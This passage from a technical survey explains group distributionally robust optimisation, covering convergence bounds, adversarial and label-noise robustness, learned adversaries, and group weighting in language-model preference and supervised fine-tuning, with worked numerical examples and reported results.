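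Their own algorithm uses a bandit method called Exp3-IX, which works against opponents that react to earlier moves. It records 1 − ℓ instead of ℓ, for losses between 0 and 1, and divides by slightly more than the weight:

s_g = (1 − ℓ)/(q_g + γ)

The update then lowers the drawn group's weight in proportion to exp(−η_q s_g). A draw from a group with weight 0.001 and a loss of 0.2 would be recorded as 800 without γ, but is recorded as 400 with γ = 0.001. γ therefore prevents any single draw from having an extreme effect. It also makes the records slightly too small on average, most of all for groups with little weight, so these groups keep a little more weight than they otherwise would.

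With this change the error is of order √(m log m / T) with high probability, and the algorithm needs about m log m / ε² examples, a factor of log m above the lower bound. According to Zhang, Bai and colleagues, bandit researchers conjecture that this factor can't be removed when the opponent reacts. For 100 groups log m is 4.6, so the question matters more in theory than in practice.

Real groups also differ in size. For this case, the same paper's method draws larger batches from larger groups and scales the groups' losses to match. Leaving out logarithms, its bound on the error for a group with n_g examples is 1/n_min + 1/√n_g, where n_min is the size of the smallest group. With groups of 10,000 and 100 examples, the bounds are 0.02 and 0.11. Training on the large group alone would give about 0.01, so in this analysis including the small group adds only about 0.01 to the large group's bound.

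### Multi-distribution learning

The bounds so far depend on D and G, which suit models with continuous parameters and convex losses. In multi-distribution learning, learning theorists study the same game for classifiers whose predictions are either right or wrong, and let the learner choose which of m data distributions to sample next. They measure the complexity of the class of classifiers by its VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For classifiers that divide a plane with a straight line, d is 3.

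Learning one distribution takes about d/ε² examples. Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023), in *Open Problem*, asked whether about (d + m)/ε² are enough for m distributions. The two best bounds at the time required more, by about dm/ε in one case and d/ε⁴ in the other. With d = 1,000, m = 20 and ε = 0.05, and ignoring logarithmic factors, (d + m)/ε² is 408,000 examples. The first bound adds 400,000 to this and the second adds almost 160 million, while learning each distribution separately takes 8 million in total.

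They also showed why the usual proof would not work. An adversary that fixes its schedule of distributions in advance can force any learner in such a class to have an average regret of order √(dm/N) with N examples, so the proof would require as many examples as learning each distribution separately. A better bound therefore has to use the fact that the real adversary follows a known rule and cannot present distributions in an arbitrary order.

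Within months, two papers showed that the answer is yes. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues reach (d + m)/ε² up to logarithmic factors by tracking how far the Hedge weights can move over a whole run, which lets the algorithm reuse examples from earlier rounds. Their method needs only a routine that minimises average loss on a given dataset. Peng (2023), in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, comes within a slightly larger factor of the same bound, but the algorithm takes exponential time.

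The output is a randomised classifier, which picks one of many models at random for each prediction, like the coin toss between θ₁ and θ₂. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues prove that a learner restricted to a single model from the class can need dm/ε² examples, so the saving disappears. This limits the result's practical use, because a hospital or a bank may not accept a system that can give different answers to the same input.

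The learner must also be able to choose which group the next example comes from. Awasthi and colleagues point out that dm/ε² is again unavoidable with a dataset collected beforehand. If that dataset has 56 photographs of waterbirds on land, no sampling rule can add another. Group DRO on a fixed dataset draws the same images repeatedly, so the convergence bounds describe only how close it gets to the lowest worst-group training loss. A developer who is still collecting data can use the weights to decide which group to photograph or survey next.

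### Ignoring the easy groups

The lower bound of Soma and colleagues uses groups whose losses are almost equal, so the learner can never rule any of them out. Nguyen, Mehta and Guzmán (2024) study problems where a few groups have clearly higher losses than the rest in *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization*. They call a problem (λ, β)-sparse if, for every θ, there is a set of at most β groups whose losses all exceed those of the other groups by at least λ.

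Their algorithm draws a preliminary sample from every group and uses it in each round to find the high-loss set. The adversary then chooses only within that set, a variant of the bandit problem in which some machines are temporarily switched off. For a model with n parameters, and leaving out logarithms, the number of examples is of order

mn/λ² + (G²D² + β)/ε²

The number of groups m now appears only in the first term, which does not grow as the target error ε shrinks. With 10 groups, 5 parameters, λ = 0.1, β = 2 and ε = 0.001, the part of the sample count that comes from the groups falls from 10 million to about 2 million. These figures leave out constants, and the proof's constant for the preliminary sample is about 38,000, large enough to cancel the reduction in this example. The condition also excludes some simple problems, such as the two-group example, where the losses are equal at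 the saddle point, so β has to be 2 and the method gives no improvement.

On the Adult dataset, with ten groups, a variant of the algorithm that estimates λ as it runs saved more examples than the formula suggests. The variant found high-loss sets of at most three groups within the first 3,000 rounds. It brought the error below 0.00004 with well under 400,000 examples, while the method that draws from every group had not done so after nearly a million. Over 60% of the variant's draws came from one group, American Indian and Eskimo women, who are 186 of the 48,842 people in the data. The experiment treats these 186 people as the whole population. A sample of that size is too small to estimate a real group's loss to within 0.00004, so the result shows faster optimisation but is little evidence of accuracy on new people.

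### Any number of examples per round

The methods above draw either one example per round or one from every group. Modern hardware processes many examples at once, and the number available can change during training, for instance when phones in a federated system lose their connection. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) allows each round to use any number of examples r between 1 and m.

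In each round, one of the r examples comes from a group drawn with probabilities q, and the model takes its gradient step on that example. The other r − 1 come from different groups, chosen uniformly at random from the rest, and only the weight update uses them. With 12 groups and r = 4, a group with weight 0.01 is sampled in about 28% of rounds, compared with 1% when r = 1. The adversary's recorded losses then need much smaller corrections and vary less.

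For a constant r, the error after t rounds is of order √(m log m / (rt)). Since rt is the total number of examples, this method needs about as many examples as the others but fewer rounds. In tests with linear classifiers, the one-example method took between 5 and 13 times as long to reach the same worst-group loss. On CivilComments, with features from a fixed language model, this method reached a loss of 0.64 in 7.0 seconds, while the one-example method took 78.8 seconds.

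### Where neural networks leave the theory

Every convergence result above for models with continuous parameters assumes convex losses, but neural network losses are not convex in the parameters. Step 1 of the central proof therefore fails, because averaging the parameters of two good networks can produce a bad one. The bound on the model's regret also fails, because gradient descent may end far from the best single choice in hindsight. A saddle point is not guaranteed to exist either, so the two players may have nothing to converge to.

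Some recent theorems handle this by assumption. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling*, a 2026 paper on agents that learn several tasks at once, proves a regret bound for its adversary but assumes that the model has low regret. The theorem shows that the task weights will not be the weak point, but leaves open whether training a network meets the assumption. Panaganti and colleagues also prove a no-regret result, but treat the result as a design principle when they apply it to language models.

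The theory also describes the averaged model, while developers deploy the last model or the one that did best on validation data. The averaged and deployed models can behave differently even in convex games. For example, suppose two groups have losses 1 + θ and 1 − θ, with θ between −1 and 1. The saddle point is θ = 0 with equal weights, where both losses are 1. Whenever θ is positive, the first group's weight grows, which pushes θ down past zero. The second group's weight then grows and pushes θ back up.

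With both step sizes at 0.1, θ starting at 0.2 and the group weights starting equal, one loop around the saddle point takes about 63 steps. If the weights update before the model, as in Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm, the model and weights keep circling at roughly the same distance from the saddle point. The final model's worst-group loss is between 1.0 and 1.2, depending on when training stops, but θ averaged over a full loop is close to 0. If the model and weights update simultaneously, their distance from the saddle point grows by about a third with each loop.

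Curved losses dampen this motion. In the example with θ² and 2(1 − θ)², small steps bring the last model to the saddle point too. But Nguyen and colleagues describe convergence of the last model in games with random sampling as an open problem. For networks, nobody has shown that the curvature of the loss always dampens the motion.

### Evidence from training

Group DRO has worked on neural networks in cases that its theory does not explain. Sagawa and colleagues' gains with regularised networks came from a single network kept from each run, not from an average. Panaganti and colleagues used an adversary of the GDRO-EXP3 type on language models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. On average, the share of mathematics problems that the models solved at least once in eight attempts was 10.6% higher, in relative terms, than with ordinary training. They grouped problems by current difficulty,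 so a problem changes group as the model improves, and the game itself changes during training.

These results show that the final models are useful. Nobody knows the lowest possible worst-group loss for a large network, so the results do not show that training came near it or reached a saddle point.

A developer can still check the adversary's play by subtracting the weighted loss Σ q_g L_g from the largest group loss. The difference is how much the adversary could gain at that moment by changing its weights. If it stays large, the weights are lagging behind the losses or η_q is too small. If the same groups keep taking turns having the highest loss, the players may be circling, and smaller steps or an average over recent models could help. Choosing the saved model by worst-group validation accuracy also protects against stopping at a bad point in the cycle.

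## Adversaries that alter, corrupt or reshape the data

The adversary in the group DRO game is a mathematical device that can change the weight of each group, but not the photographs or their labels. A real attacker may be able to change both, and new data can differ from the training data in ways that no mixture of the groups reproduces.

| What the adversary does | What it may change | What it must know | What training against it buys |
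|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses group weights | The share of each group | The model's loss on each group | A low loss on any mixture of the groups |
| Alters inputs | Each input, by a limited amount | Usually the model's gradients | Correct answers despite small changes |
| Corrupts training data | Some of the labels or examples | Nothing for random errors, group membership for errors aimed at a rare group | A usable model from partly wrong data |
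| Brings new kinds of data | Anything | Nothing | Protection only if the uncertainty set contains the new data |

### Low group losses and fragile inputs

A model can do well on every group and still fail when someone makes tiny changes to its inputs. In *Learning Representations Robust to Group Shifts and Adversarial Examples*, Chiu and Ma (2022) trained a ResNet50 with group DRO to recognise blond hair in CelebA, and its worst-group accuracy was 86.6%. They then changed each pixel in whichever direction raised the loss, by at most 2/255 of its range, which is too little for a person to notice. Worst-group accuracy fell to 5.5% on the altered images.

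Many small changes can add up. In a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs and weights of 0.01, changing every input by 0.008 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 0.8. The guarantee for mixtures of groups does not cover the altered photographs, because they do not come from any of the groups' distributions.

Group DRO even seems to have made this model more fragile. Its average accuracy fell from 94.8% to 36.1% on the altered images, while an ERM model's fell from 95.8% to 73.0%.

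### Wasserstein balls and adversarial training

The usual defence is adversarial training, which alters each training example to raise the loss and then trains the model on the altered version. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, showed how this fits into distributionally robust optimisation. Their uncertainty set is a Wasserstein ball, which contains every distribution within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the training data. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average amount by which the examples of one must be moved to match the other. The ball therefore includes distributions with inputs that never occurred in training, which reweighting cannot produce. In their experiments, they measured movement by the squared distance between inputs and did not allow labels to change.

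Finding the worst distribution in the ball is intractable for a neural network. Sinha and colleagues instead charge the adversary a price γ for each unit of cost, which splits the problem into a separate one for each example z₀:

φ(z₀) = max over z of ℓ(z) − γ c(z, z₀)

Here ℓ is the loss and c is the cost of moving z₀ to z. Each training step takes an example z₀, moves it to a new point z by gradient ascent, and updates the model on z.

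Suppose the loss is z², the original example is z₀ = 1 and the penalty for moving it is γ(z − 1)². At γ = 3 the adversary moves the example to 1.5, which raises the loss from 1 to 2.25. At γ = 2 it moves the example to 2, where the loss is 4. At γ = 1 or below, the loss grows faster than the penalty, so the example moves without limit. In general, gradient ascent reliably finds the worst change when γ is high compared with how sharply the loss curves as the input changes, but may miss it when γ is lower.

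The method also yields a certificate, an upper bound on the expected loss under any distribution within ρ. Apart from an error term for limited data, the bound is γρ plus the average of φ. In the example with γ = 3, φ is 2.25 − 0.75 = 1.5. For ρ = 0.25 the bound is 2.25, which equals the true worst case. For ρ = 1 it is 4.5, while the true worst case is 4. Sinha and colleagues warn that the error term may be too large for security-critical uses.

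They tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using a network with smooth activation functions. All the methods they compared classified at least 99% of unaltered test digits correctly. Their method resisted small changes at least as well as other forms of adversarial training, but did worse against large ones. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as with ERM.

### Combining group shifts with altered inputs

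Robustness to altered inputs does not protect rare groups either. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* compared methods on the Adult income data, with six groups defined by race and income. Sinha and colleagues' method, which trains for this kind of robustness, had a worst-group accuracy of 2.9%, while ERM reached 8.2% and group DRO 56.1%.

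Chiu and Ma combine the two kinds of robustness in a single objective:

minimise over θ: max over g of the average over group g of [max over δ of ℓ(θ; x + δ)]

where δ is a small change to the input x. The program picks a group, alters a batch of its images in five gradient steps, raises the group's weight according to the loss on the altered images, and updates the model on them.

| CelebA accuracy, % | Average | Average, altered images | Worst group | Worst group, altered images |
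|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.8 | 73.0 | 70.5 | 1.6 |
| Adversarial training | 96.0 | 95.1 | 73.0 | 37.7 |
| Group DRO | 94.8 | 36.1 | 86.6 | 5.5 |
| Both combined | 95.2 | 93.5 | 86.6 | 83.8 |

Combining group DRO with adversarial training keeps group DRO's accuracy on unaltered images, and worst-group accuracy falls by less than three percentage points when the images are altered. On CIFAR-10, with each class as a group and changes of up to 8/255, the combination correctly classified 61.3% of altered images in the worst class, compared with 51.4% for adversarial training alone.

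The combined method also multiplies each attack step by the group's weight. With five steps of 0.01, the attack never reaches the full change of 2/255 during training on images from a group whose weight is below about 0.16. Weighting the steps made little difference on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy on altered images was 83.3% without it. Average accuracy, also without it, was slightly higher on altered images (95.3%) than on unaltered ones (95.2%). Either the attack was weak or the two figures come from different stages of training, so a stronger attack might well lower the results.

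The Adult study gives each group its own Wasserstein ball. At each step, the program alters every record by gradient ascent, computes each group's loss on the altered records, then updates the group weights and the model. The researchers trained on data with equal numbers of people at each level of education and tested on data with the natural proportions, so the data within each group also shifted.

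Over ten runs, the method's worst-group accuracy was 61.3 ± 6.1%, compared with 56.1 ± 3.9% for group DRO. These ranges overlap, and the researchers chose γ by tuning. In further tests, they varied the share of highly educated people from 10% to 90%. The method's worst-group accuracy stayed at 60–63%, while group DRO's was about 40–45%. This is stronger evidence for the method, although it comes from the same dataset.

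The best penalty weight was γ = 0.0001, so low that altering a record was barely penalised. The number and size of the ascent steps, rather than the Wasserstein penalty, probably limited the changes. If so, the experiment supports training on altered records but provides little evidence about the certified form of robustness, which needs a high γ.

### Divergence balls

A developer without group labels can still let an adversary reweight individual examples. The uncertainty set is then a divergence ball, which contains every reweighting within a fixed distance of the original training distribution, as measured by a statistical divergence such as Kullback–Leibler. CVaR on individual examples works similarly, but limits each example's weight directly.

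Unfortunately, these balls protect arbitrary sets of examples as well as meaningful groups. Spreading all the weight evenly over a fraction p of the training data gives a distribution whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the full data is log(1/p). For the 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 Waterbirds images, this is log(85.6) = 4.45. The divergence depends only on the size of the subset, so a ball large enough to include this group also includes every other set of 56 images, such as the 56 worst photographs or the 56 images with the most misleading labels.

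Another common measure, the χ² divergence, is half the average squared difference between each example's new weight and its ordinary weight of 1. To include a group with prevalence p, the ball needs a radius of at least ½(1/p − 1). *DORO* uses ½(1/p − 1)², which is much larger for rare groups. At p = 0.1 it gives 40.5, although 4.5 would be enough.

A larger set of distributions offers more protection in theory, but there may be no model that does well on all of them. In *DORO*'s experiments on CelebA, protecting every subset as small as the rarest group was too pessimistic to be useful. That group made up about 0.8% of the data, yet CVaR and χ² training both achieved their highest worst-group accuracy when set to protect subsets of 10% of the data or more.

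### Learned adversaries

In *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*, Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2022) use a second neural network as the adversary, looking for a compromise between predefined groups and arbitrary subsets. They argue that an uncertainty set should cover the test distributions that matter and still allow some model to do well on all of them.

An earlier method, P-DRO, trains a generative model to represent the worst distribution directly. The model learns to assign high probability to examples on which the classifier has a high loss, without moving too far from the training data. It must compute the exact probability of each example, which is practical for short texts but was too slow for the images tested.

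Their newer method, RP-DRO, needs only the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common an example is in the worst distribution than in the training data. The second network reads an input and its label and outputs a number f. In a batch of n examples, example i gets the weight

r_i = exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

The classifier takes steps to lower the weighted loss while the adversary takes steps to raise it, with a penalty on uneven weights. Normalising the weights within each batch avoids running the adversary over the whole dataset, but an example in a batch of one always gets a weight of 1, which reduces training to empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

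Michel and colleagues tested these methods on two image datasets and two text datasets. Biased SST contains sentences to classify as positive or negative, with an added word that appears mostly in the positive ones. FDCL18 contains tweets labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or normal, and each of its groups combines a label with a dialect.

| Worst-group accuracy, % | Biased SST | FDCL18 | Waterbirds | CelebA |
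|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.2 | 19.6 | 68.3 | 40.3 |
| Example-level CVaR | 24.4 | 11.2 | 44.7 | 36.0 |
| Kullback–Leibler ball | 28.1 | 17.5 | 72.2 | 43.3 |
| P-DRO | 35.0 | 30.3 | not tested | not tested |
| RP-DRO | 50.7 | 53.5 | 73.5 | 55.8 |
| Group DRO with known groups | 67.7 | 55.2 | 85.6 | 89.2 |

The learned ratio does much better than the other methods that don't use group labels on both sets of texts, and it almost matches group DRO on the tweets. This is probably because the network computes each weight from the example's content, so similar examples get similar weights and the network can't easily single out one garbled tweet.

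The advantage is smaller on images. The gap between RP-DRO and the Kullback–Leibler ball on Waterbirds is within the variation between runs, and RP-DRO achieves less than a third of group DRO's improvement over ERM on CelebA. Michel and colleagues also chose the final RP-DRO models without group labels, which makes the task harder. When a developer knows which groups matter, restricting the adversary to mixtures of those groups is clearly the better choice. This doesn't protect groups missing from the list, for which a learned adversary is more promising than a divergence ball.

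### When high loss means a wrong label

A high loss can mean a neglected example or a wrong label, and weighting by loss does not distinguish between them. Scattered wrong labels do the most harm to methods that weight individual examples, as the earlier comparison with CVaR across groups showed.

*DORO* tested CVaR and χ² training on COMPAS, a set of records for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. On the 5,049 training records, both methods were less accurate than ERM and their accuracy fluctuated. Five rounds of training an ERM model and removing the 200 records with the highest loss left 4,049 records, on which both methods became stable. Flipping a fifth of the labels made them unstable again, while ERM changed only slightly. The flipping is stronger evidence that wrong labels cause the instability, because removing high-loss records may also have removed people who were unusual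 but correctly labelled.

The remedy in *DORO* assumes that the training data are a mixture:

P_train = (1 − ε) P + ε P̃

P is the clean distribution, and P̃ can be any distribution, including one that an attacker chose. In each batch, the program discards the fraction ε of examples with the highest losses and applies CVaR or χ² training to the rest. The ten losses in the earlier CVaR example run from 0.1 to 3.0, and their CVaR at α = 0.2 is 2.1. With ε = 0.1, the program drops the loss of 3.0, and the CVaR of the other nine falls to 1.02.

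| Worst-group accuracy, % | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8 | 53.9 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.2 | 66.4 | 63.9 |
| CVaR after discarding | 69.1 | 72.2 | 68.0 |
| χ² | 67.3 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| χ² after discarding | 69.2 | 68.3 | 67.2 |

Discarding helped in every case, although several of the differences are within the margin of error. It also made training steadier on CelebA, reducing the standard deviation of CVaR's worst-group accuracy between passes from 21.5 points to 16.8. ERM's standard deviation was 8.6 points. None of the methods used group labels in training, but the researchers used them on validation data to choose the models.

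The program could discard the examples it should protect. On CelebA the best ε was 0.005, which discards about 810 images per pass, and the training set has only 1,387 images of blond men. If the model still misclassifies many of these images, they will be among those with the highest losses. Worst-group accuracy fell when ε was larger.

The theory is of little help for groups this small. One theorem bounds the worst-group loss on clean data by the larger of two terms, one of which is (3σ/α)√(ε/(1 − ε)), where α is the smallest group's share and σ² bounds the average squared loss. With α = 0.008 and ε = 0.005, the bound is at least 27σ. The limit on the average squared loss already keeps the average loss of a group that size below about 11σ, so the theorem gives no further guarantee.

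*DORO* leaves a version for group DRO to future work. The obvious version would discard the examples with the highest losses within each group, but in a group of 56 images, a 5% cut would remove only about three, and those could easily be valid images rather than outliers.

### Weights that do not use the loss

POTER, the transport-based method described earlier, avoids the problem because it weights images by how closely they resemble rare-group reference images of the same class, not by their loss. If a landbird on land is mislabelled "waterbird", POTER compares it with waterbirds on land. The image shares their background but shows a different kind of bird, so it gets a low weight however high its loss is. A correctly labelled waterbird on land gets a high weight. On the original Waterbirds data, the average weight was 10.2 for waterbirds on land and 0.3 for landbirds on land, where 1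 is the weight in ordinary training.

Jo and colleagues also tested a harder kind of corruption, in which only the rare groups contain wrong labels. When 60% of the labels in these groups are wrong, only about 22 of the 56 waterbirds on land still have the right label, and about 110 landbirds on water are labelled as waterbirds. Most of the images from which the model should learn to ignore the background now have labels that match the background.

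POTER was compared with KNN-RAD, which corrects labels using each image's nearest neighbours and then refits the last layer. As the label error rate in the rare groups rose from 10% to 60%, KNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.1% to 7.5%, because it cannot correct a label when most of the neighbours' labels are also wrong. POTER still reached 78.3% on Waterbirds at the 60% rate, and 84.8% on CelebA.

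POTER's advantage depends on a validation set with correct class and group labels, which these tests left uncorrupted. An attacker who could also change that set would control the reference images. Jo and colleagues leave open what to do when a group is missing from the validation set.

### A guarantee for one neuron

The convergence proofs for group DRO assume convex losses, and most don't account for wrong labels. In *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a result for a single neuron, a non-convex model, when the labels in the data may be wrong in any way. The neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies an activation function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero.

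Let w* be the parameters with the lowest worst-case loss over the group weights, and OPT their loss on their worst group. With enough data from each group, the parameters ŵ that the algorithm returns satisfy, with high probability,

‖ŵ − w*‖² ≤ C × OPT + ε

where C is a constant and ε can be as small as the developer likes. If some neuron fits every group almost perfectly, OPT is close to zero and the algorithm nearly recovers it. Corrupted labels raise OPT and loosen the guarantee, and more data cannot make up for this. Some such loss is unavoidable, because earlier hardness results rule out an efficient algorithm that always matches the best neuron, even with one group.

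The guarantee applies to the final model, whereas the results for convex games apply to an average over training. It requires that extreme inputs be rare and that the inputs in every group vary enough in every direction. The constants are so large that, for a ReLU neuron whose inputs have a tail parameter of 1, the proof's formula allows a loss more than a trillion times OPT. Cao and colleagues did not try to reduce them, and the theorem is valuable because it shows that an efficient algorithm exists.

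Unlike ordinary group DRO, the algorithm extrapolates the group weights from their latest change before using them to update the model. If a weight has just risen from 0.3 to 0.4 and the step sizes are equal, the next model update uses 0.5. The extrapolation takes little memory because there are far fewer groups than parameters. An optional penalty keeps the weights from becoming too uneven.

Cao and colleagues tried this update on the 1.3-billion-parameter language model Sheared LLaMA. They continued its training with the dynamic batch loading of Xia and colleagues, and in a second run replaced only the rule for changing the domain weights. After 92.4 million tokens, average accuracy on 11 tasks was 49.87% with the new rule and 48.91% with the old one.

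About two-thirds of this gain comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 56.4% to 63.6%. On the other ten tasks the average gain was 0.34 points: five improved, four got worse and one was unchanged. Cao and colleagues present the test as an illustration. It used no deliberately corrupted data, and less than 0.2% of the 50 billion tokens that Xia and colleagues had used to train the model after pruning.

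## Group weights in fine-tuning language models

Pretraining produces a language model that can continue almost any text, and fine-tuning trains it further for particular uses. Developers have used group weights during fine-tuning to serve people with different preferences, to teach the model difficult kinds of label, and to focus training on mathematics problems that the model solves only some of the time.

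| Method | Group | Loss | What the weights change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group robust preference optimisation | People from one population, such as a country | How poorly the model fits that population's choices between responses | The size of the training step |
| STaR-DRO | Labels of one type | Error in predicting the text of the label | A multiplier on the loss |
| Prompt-GDRO | Problems with similar current success rates | The reinforcement learning loss | The size of the training step |
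| Rollout-GDRO | Problems with similar current success rates | The reinforcement learning loss plus a price per answer | The number of answers sampled per problem |

The word "group" has a different meaning in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to one prompt and calls that set a group. Group robust preference optimisation has the same abbreviation, but its groups are sets of people. *RLHF* (2025), a survey of preference training, calls the second method GR-DPO to avoid confusion.

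### Training on the preferences of several populations

Preference training uses comparisons in which a person saw two responses to a prompt and chose one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) measures how far training has shifted the model towards the chosen response y_w and away from the rejected one y_l:

h = log[π_θ(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] − log[π_θ(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)]

Here π_θ is the probability that the model gives a response, and π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The loss is −log σ(βh), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) and β is a constant. The loss is 0.69 when training has not changed the model and 0.13 when βh is 2.

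Averaging the DPO loss over all comparisons favours the groups that supplied most of them. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024), Ramesh, Hu and colleagues instead minimise the highest average loss of any group. They also add the group's name to the prompt, so the model can learn to answer different groups differently.

The algorithm draws comparisons in their training proportions p_g and corrects for this in both updates:

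q_g ← q_g × exp(η_q ℓ / p_g), rescaled to sum to 1

θ ← θ − η_θ (q_g / p_g) ∇ℓ

A group with a tenth of the data comes up a tenth of the time, but each draw counts ten times as much, so its weight does not depend on its size. (The published algorithm gives the loss without its minus sign. Taken literally, that would move weight towards the groups with the lowest loss.)

The main experiment used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each option. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, on the answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Each training pair had the country's most popular option as the preferred answer and another option, picked at random, as the rejected one. They used a variant of DPO with a squared loss and averaged the results over five runs. The robust version had a lower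 loss and higher accuracy on the worst-served country than the ordinary version, and its losses differed less between countries.

Of the five groups, the two with the highest losses gained weight during training. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, these were Egypt and Japan, which supplied 570 and 712 of the 2,539 sets of answers. Equal fixed weights for every country would then have lowered their combined weight from 50% to 40%, so adaptive weights had a clear advantage here. In tests on synthetic data, the robust method also beat weighting by inverse group size. Ramesh and colleagues found that the method had little advantage over ordinary training when groups were similar in both size and difficulty.

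### When groups want different answers

The argument for the worst-group objective is strongest when an average hides a persistent failure. *DARC* (2026), a paper on handling disagreement when a model generates its answers, cites evidence that annotators disagree systematically and that training on average scores can hide persistent failures for some populations.

Suppose 90% of the comparisons come from people who prefer response A, 10% come from people who prefer B, and the prompt does not identify the group. Let d be β times the model's shift towards A. The majority's loss is −log σ(d) and the minority's is −log σ(−d).

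| | Shift towards A, d | Majority loss | Minority loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average objective | 2.2 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.33 |
| Worst-group objective | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The worst-group solution, d = 0, leaves the model's original preference between A and B unchanged, so it is not necessarily an even compromise. If the original model strongly favoured A, it still does. The solution would also be the same if the minority made up 1% or 0.1% of the data, so the outcome depends heavily on who counts as a group.

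Excess loss does not resolve this conflict. A model trained for either group alone could bring that group's loss close to zero, so there is almost nothing to subtract. Excess loss does help with a group whose members disagree, because no model can fit their choices well. The survey experiment used only each country's most popular option as the winner, so a country split 51 to 49 looked unanimous, and minorities within countries had no protection.

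Naming the group in the prompt removes much of the conflict between groups, because the model no longer has to give everyone the same response. Groups then compete mainly for the model's limited capacity and training time, and raising the weight of the worst-served group is easier to defend. This works only if the user's group is known and the response affects only that user. When a model summarises a political dispute for a mixed audience, for example, it has to give every group the same text.

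Loss is also a poor measure of how badly off people are. A comparison records which response someone chose, but not how much the choice mattered to them. Mild dislike of a writing style can produce the same loss as an objection to an insulting answer. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-group objective can be too conservative. They offer a version that mixes it with average loss, but leave the developer to choose the mixture. Capping each group's weight would also limit the influence of a very small group.

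Later work has mostly widened the uncertainty set. *TPO* (2026) points out that group DRO treats the data within each group as fixed, although people may ask new questions or change their minds. TPO's uncertainty set covers shifts in the mix of groups, the prompts within each group, and the preferences for a given prompt.

*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) addresses a different problem, that a recorded ranking of several responses may be wrong. K responses have K! possible rankings, or 120 for five, but the worst ranking for the model is the reverse of its own, so the program can find it by sorting. In the experiments, the method largely preserved performance with clean labels and improved it with noisy ones. Because it treats disagreement as error, it offers no particular protection to a minority that really prefers something else.

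### STaR-DRO and the labelling of medical messages

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce correct outputs. Fodeh and colleagues used 1,268 sentences from secure messages between patients and clinicians. For each sentence, the model had to list the kinds of communication present, such as giving information or sharing a decision, with a more specific sub-code and the supporting words for each. The nine kinds of communication, or main codes, were the groups. Two of them accounted for over 65% of all labels, and the rarest had 26 examples.

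The loss of a group is the average error on the tokens that make up its labels. STaR-DRO keeps a moving average of this loss, which is why its name includes the word "stateful". It divides the average by the mean for the groups in the current batch to get a relative difficulty a_g, where 1 is average. It then updates the weights:

q_g ← max(q_g^(ν−1) + (ν−1) η_q a_g − λ, 0)^(1/(ν−1))

The program chooses λ so that the weights sum to 1. The constant ν comes from a generalised entropy proposed by the physicist Constantino Tsallis. As ν approaches 1, the rule approaches the usual exponential update. The simplest case is ν = 2, where the program adds η_q a_g to each group's weight, subtracts one common number from every weight and replaces negative results with zero. For three equally weighted groups with losses of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.5 and η_q = 0.1, the weights become 0.259, 0.312 and 0.429 after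 one step, and the easiest group's weight reaches exactly zero on the fifth step. Fodeh and colleagues used values of ν between 1.1 and 1.3.

Each group's weight is converted into a multiplier on its loss. A group with no more than an equal share of the weight gets a multiplier of 1, and the multiplier rises towards a ceiling of 10 to 30 as the weight grows. With nine groups and a ceiling of 10, a group with 20% of the weight gets a multiplier of 2.6. Fodeh and colleagues present this as a way to emphasise hard groups without suppressing easy ones. But the objective also divides by the sum of the multipliers, so in a batch of three examples with multipliers of 2.6, 1 and 1, each easy example's share of the loss falls from 33% to 22%. The ceiling only limits how far that share can fall.

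They compared the method with ordinary fine-tuning and standard group DRO on Llama models of four sizes. Both robust methods started reweighting in the second of three passes through the data. The table gives the main codes' F1 score, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the model finds.

| Main-code F1, % | Ordinary fine-tuning | Group DRO | STaR-DRO |
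|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 77.9 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| 3 billion | 78.9 | 76.7 | 80.0 |
| 8 billion | 78.6 | 76.9 | 79.8 |
| 70 billion | 79.2 | 80.0 | 81.5 |

STaR-DRO scored about one point higher on average than ordinary fine-tuning on both the main codes and the sub-codes. The paper describes an improvement at all four model sizes, but the smallest model's main-code score fell by 0.08 points. Standard group DRO lowered the scores of the three smaller models. On the 3-billion-parameter model, removing the bounded multipliers changed STaR-DRO's 1.1-point gain into a 0.6-point loss, so limiting the weights' effect seems essential.

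The differences in group loss are larger. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the loss on the code for patients' partnership behaviour fell from 0.496 to 0.247, and it also fell for the other eight groups. Across eight models from three families, the loss fell in 70 of 72 combinations of model and group. Many of these reductions did not change which label the model chose, so they had little effect on F1.

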